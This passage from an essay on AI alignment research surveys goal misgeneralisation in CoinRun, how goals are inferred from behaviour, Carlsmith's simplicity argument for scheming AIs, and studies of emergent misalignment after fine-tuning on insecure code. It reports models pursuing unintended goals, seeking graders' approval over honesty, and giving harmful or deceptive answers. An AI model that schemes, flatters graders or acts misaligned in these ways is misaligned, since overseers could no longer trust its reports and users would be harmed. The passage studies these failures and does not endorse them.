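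Othello shows a similar contrast. A network trained on random games passed the consistency tests and played almost perfectly after forced changes, while one trained on championship games failed both. Championship games leave out most of the positions that bad moves lead to, but the training set also had only about 112,000 of them, compared with 20 million random games, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

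In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right, so they seemed to represent only as much of the board as their original task required. This partial representation was still useful, since a transformer trained first on legal moves predicted which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% without that training.

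Across five architectures, networks whose guesses followed the true board more closely tended to do better on three new tasks of this kind. The correlation ranged from about 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and the measure of success, but five networks are too few to estimate it precisely.

A developer who wants to know how a system will behave in new situations should therefore check whether it responds consistently when the same situation arises in different ways, and whether altering its internal state changes its behaviour as expected. The distinctions its training rewarded also matter, as the shortest-path network's trouble with wrong turns illustrates.

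## What simplicity implies about the goals of trained systems

Claim 4 is partly about goals. An agent can earn full reward in training while pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

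During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so which goal the agent learned depended on its inductive bias. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agents ignored it less often. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the agents were given more keys than chests, they kept collecting keys they had no use for.

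To explain such results by saying that the agents learned the simpler goal, we have to assume that the agents had goals and that we can tell which of two goals is simpler.

### Goals as short descriptions of behaviour

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that beliefs and desires are real in the same way as patterns in data. On this view, a pattern exists if the data can be compressed, even slightly. His example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, that alternate between ten black and ten white. Listing the dots takes 900 bits, while the rule for printing them is very short. If nine dots are wrong, listing the exceptions adds about 10 bits each, and the total is still far below 900. If a quarter are wrong, even the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, so the rule saves little. If half are wrong, it saves nothing, and on this view there is no longer a pattern.

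We can treat a taxi driver's behaviour in the same way. The full list of routes through Manhattan contains about 670 million moves. We could instead describe the behaviour with a street map, the rule "take the shortest route to the address", and a list of exceptions, which is far shorter if the exceptions are few. When we predict behaviour from beliefs and goals, we take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. The predictions needn't be exact to shorten the description. Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually eliminates only about 90% of the legal moves, but that still saves 3.3 bits per move.

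Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by its output for each input, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from a system's behaviour alone, the probability that it is an agent rather than a device. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the method gives simpler goals more weight, as Solomonoff's learner does with programs, and assumes that an agent takes the best action except when it occasionally acts at random.

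Suppose a robot always steps towards its charger. We can describe it as a device, using a table of its moves, or as an agent, using the charger's position and a program for finding routes. On a floor of 64 squares, a table with one of four directions for each square takes 128 bits, which is probably less than the program. On a floor of a million squares, the table takes 2 million bits, while the charger's position takes only 20, so the description as an agent is much shorter. But a robot that always moves right is simpler to describe as a device. The same could be true of the CoinRun agents, which may have had a habit of moving right instead of a goal of reaching the end.

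The method is hard to apply to real systems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small grid worlds. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since one can generally interpret the same system as an agent in many ways.

### Telling goals from errors

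A taxi driver who takes the long way round may want a quick trip but have forgotten a street, or may want a higher fare and be taking the long route on purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a preference for simple explanations can't settle such questions, even for an observer who knows what the driver would do in every situation.

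They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R says how good each action is in each state, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. All of the agent's skill and all of its errors belong to the planner. A pair (p, R) explains the policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Three explanations fit every policy:

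- The planner always produces π, and the reward is zero for everything.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

According to these explanations, the driver wants nothing, does exactly what they want at every corner, or does the worst possible thing at every corner. None of these explanations would help determine whether the long route was a mistake.

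To see that these explanations are also among the simplest, take the shortest program for any pair that explains π. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three explanations above. Each of them therefore satisfies

K(explanation) ≤ K(shortest pair that explains π) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of those few instructions. Reversing the signs is just as cheap. A driver who wants to arrive early and plans well behaves in the same way as one who wants to arrive late and plans as badly as possible, and the two descriptions have almost the same length.

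The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language that made the correct explanation the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation of human behavior most people would accept is much more complex than the simplest one. It would have to include detailed facts about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If an AI system really consisted of a short planner and a short goal, the true explanation could be among the shortest, but the explanation with both signs reversed would be about as short.

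People judge one another's goals, so they must rely on further assumptions about what counts as rational. Orseau and colleagues get an answer because they fix the planner in advance and treat errors as random. Their method could go wrong with a driver who forgets the same street every day, because that error is systematic. The theorem also concerns only behaviour, whereas researchers can look inside a network. In the Sokoban agent they found a plan and changed it, though anyone who finds a plan still has to work out what goal it serves.

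### The argument that training favours simple goals

Even if we can't infer a goal from behaviour, we might predict which goals training tends to produce. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that training could produce a network that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. One reason is that a search procedure and an objective can store a complicated policy compactly. The internal objective only has to match the designers' objective during training, and a simplicity bias favours one that is easy to state in terms of what the system observes. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but gave them an aversion to pain. A baby that cared only about spreading its genes would need a very complex world model to work out how stubbing its toe affected that goal.

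In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines a later version of the argument. It concerns systems that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, for the sake of some other goal. The argument has four steps:

1. Training favours simple solutions.
2. A highly capable system needs a detailed world model and a way of planning, whatever its goal is.
3. The world model already contains many concepts, so the system can acquire a goal by pointing to one of them, which adds very little complexity.
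4. Many different goals would lead to good performance in training, so the system will probably acquire one that is especially cheap to point to, whether or not its designers intended it.

Experiments on small networks support the first step, but "simple" has several meanings. It could mean that a short program can do what the network does, or that the network uses few parameters to do it. Carlsmith finds the argument more convincing with the second meaning, because the network can use the parameters it saves to earn reward in other ways. There is also a reason to expect goals to be less simple than beliefs. A bias toward simplicity can help a learner find true beliefs in a world with many simple patterns, but unless there are objective moral facts, there is no true goal for it to help the learner find.

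The second step assumes that a system's goal is separate from the rest of it, in what Hubinger has called a "goal slot". Carlsmith doubts that real systems are organized this way. A system that behaved well only for strategic reasons might also need extra parameters to work out when to stop behaving well, which could offset any parameters saved by having a simpler goal.

### Counting the bits

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by having a simple goal. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. The average concept then takes up no more than a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. If training rewards honest answers, a model with a different goal still has to understand honesty, so it can save only on the pointer that links its goal to a concept.

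If the model has 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts, a 50-bit label can identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical concept instead of the one with the shortest label takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that the advantage of simple goals may be very small.

However, a 50-bit difference could matter even though it is a negligible share of the model's capacity. If each extra bit halved a goal's probability, as it roughly did for functions in the untrained seven-bit networks, a goal that needed 50 more bits would be about 10^15 times less likely. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on how training selects between solutions, which we can't infer for a trillion-parameter model from experiments on seven-bit functions.

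Smaller differences in simplicity can matter too. Carlsmith imagines a model that stores its concepts in order of complexity, with "pleasure" in 15th place and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, in place 125,355. Specifying the position of "pleasure" takes 4 bits, and specifying that of "wabi-sabi" takes 17. The 13-bit difference amounts to only 13 parameters if each bit takes one parameter to store, but it gives odds of 8,192 to one in favor of "pleasure" if each extra bit halves a goal's probability.

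The model might also order its concepts by how often they come up, since an efficient code gives the shortest labels to the most frequent items. A concept that accounts for one reference in a thousand gets a label of about 10 bits, and one that accounts for one in a million gets about 20. A concept that matters constantly in training could then have a short label even if it is hard to define. Without some effect of this kind, the argument has the strange implication that a model trained to collect gold coins might end up pursuing hydrogen if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, and points out that if relevance in training makes goals simpler, the intended goal becomes simpler too.

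Training data can also outweigh a difference in simplicity. Suppose a simple proxy and the intended goal call for different actions in 1% of training episodes, and following the proxy in those episodes earns less reward. The probability that 900 random episodes include no such case is 0.99^900, or about 1 in 8,500. So roughly 900 episodes are enough to cancel a 13-bit simplicity advantage, and 3,450 are enough for 50 bits. But if the two goals always call for the same actions in training, as with the coin at the end of every level, more data of the same kind makes no difference. The order of learning may then matter more than the number of bits, because a goal that was useful early in training can persist if changing it brings no further reward.

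### Counting arguments

A related argument, which doesn't depend on simplicity, is that training will probably produce a goal the designers wouldn't be happy with, because most of the goals that would lead a system to behave well in training are of that kind. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise, because nearly all the functions that fit the training data do badly on new inputs. Networks often generalise anyway, so we can't infer much from the number of possibilities unless we know how likely training is to reach each one.

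This is a good objection to giving every function or goal the same weight. Supporters of the counting argument can reply that we should count parameter settings instead, or give shorter programs more weight. Their argument then depends on the same unknown facts about training as the argument from simplicity. Carlsmith also warns against confusing the two arguments, since a type of goal can be very common even if no goal of that type is simple.

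Belrose and Pope's deeper objection is that there may be no goal slot to fill. Like Dennett, they treat talk about goals as a summary of behaviour. If they are right, the number of bits in a pointer may not correspond to anything inside the network. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner had earlier proposed, in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), that learning produces many tendencies, each active in particular contexts. A CoinRun agent might have one tendency to approach a nearby coin and another to keep moving right when no coin is in sight. The local rules that researchers have found for arithmetic and Othello make this more plausible, but only indirectly, because those networks were predicting text or moves and nobody had tested them for goals.

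If capable systems hold their goals in this way, claim 4 is wrong about goals. Their behaviour might still look unified in training, where the tendencies mostly agree, but become inconsistent in situations where the tendencies conflict.

Simplicity could also make alignment easier. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth suggests that human values may be a natural concept for anyone who models the world well. If so, a capable system would learn the concept anyway, and training would only have to connect it to the system's actions. Carlsmith's estimate fits this idea, because models such as GPT-4 already represent honesty and helpfulness, and pointing to either may take only a few dozen bits.

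But other concepts may take just as few bits to specify. A model that represents honesty probably also represents "what the people grading this answer will approve of". If graders never made mistakes about honesty, pursuing either goal would produce the same reward. If they preferred a flattering falsehood in 1% of episodes, the earlier calculation would favor seeking approval over honesty by about 13 bits after 900 episodes.

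### A narrow lesson with broad effects

The best evidence about when models learn a broad lesson from training instead of a narrow one was discovered by accident. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. They called this emergent misalignment. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes, it didn't occur when Betley's team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. What the model learned therefore seemed to depend on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

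The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they elicited interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The goals "write insecure code" and "behave badly" both fit the training examples, much as two goals fitted the CoinRun levels. Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) compared such solutions in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. They trained a model to give bad advice on only one subject by penalising changes to its behaviour on others. Without the penalty, training produced a generally misaligned model. The general solution was more efficient, reaching a lower training error for a parameter change of the same size. It was also more stable, because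 small random changes to the parameters damaged it less.

Efficiency in this sense is close to Carlsmith's idea of using fewer parameters, although neither measure is a description length. A specific rule like "give bad medical advice" can be longer than a general one like "give bad advice", because it needs the general disposition plus a condition that says where to apply it, so the result is less paradoxical than it may seem.

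Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning one model, Qwen2.5-32B, on risky financial advice and varying the size of the training steps over time. None of the 29 schedules they report gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects with a similar or lower training error. In most of their runs with various models and datasets, misalignment increased as training error fell. These results are consistent with a preference for the general solution, but a different training method might still find a narrow one.

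### Did the model already have the concept?

If a goal or disposition can be a pointer to something the model already represents, there should be signs of that representation before fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for them in a 14-billion-parameter model. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The differences in its activations gave a small set of directions for each of four unrelated subjects, and these sets overlapped far more than random directions would.

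Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

These results suggest that fine-tuning used an existing representation. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment can't show that this behaviour and the general disposition are separable. It also doesn't show that the model could acquire the general disposition without increasing its error. The strongest version of this explanation predicts a direction along which the model could change its behaviour with almost no increase in error, but Nadaf looked for one and found none.

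*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a popular account in which a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them. On this account, if fine-tuning on insecure code changed the character, it would change behaviour everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far 822 test questions lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When they instead told models to act as an evil character, harm had no consistent relationship with distance.

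Superficial features of the data also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Li and colleagues also tested a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction associated with its own misalignment cut this rate to 1.3%, but removing the corresponding direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. So different datasets don't all seem to cause misalignment through the same mechanism. The models learned something broader than the training task, but it still depended on the task's subject and format.

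### How reliably it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs on insecure code. Both models had more than 200 billion parameters. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before it appeared, so stopping training early usually prevented it.

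This timing is surprising if the general solution is easier to learn. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the narrow task and the broader behaviour sometimes develop together, but more often the model masters the task first and the behaviour spreads later. In the second case, the model resembles the network that memorised sums before it learned modular addition. A more efficient solution can still take a network longer to find. When trained on bad medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, and did so much earlier, but many of the test questions were about safety and harm, which is close to what the training data taught.

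Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets. They scored the change in eight kinds of behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relationship to model size. But the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the study could not test whether the effect becomes more reliable above 200 billion. Ministral's high score may also be related to its loss of some general ability, and Qwen3.8's low score may be because the fine-tuning method had little effect on its unusual architecture.

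Models with the same rate of misalignment can also behave very differently. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions, the median gap on the behaviour where they differed most was 0.28. Some were much more deceptive than others, for instance. If simplicity selected one general disposition, we might expect the models to be more alike.

Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. In Nadaf's own training runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, but those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, the reverse of the original finding. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but largely because the responses in the good and bad examples differed in length.

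Experiments have therefore measured a preference for the more general solution in some fine-tuned models, though not in every model or dataset. This preference concerns dispositions such as giving bad advice, which a model can have without steering towards any particular outcome. The argument about simple goals requires comparing two goals that earn the same reward throughout training, such as answering honestly and winning graders' approval. Researchers could apply the same tests of efficiency and stability to that pair, but none of these experiments has done so, and which goal would be simplest for an advanced system remains unmeasured.
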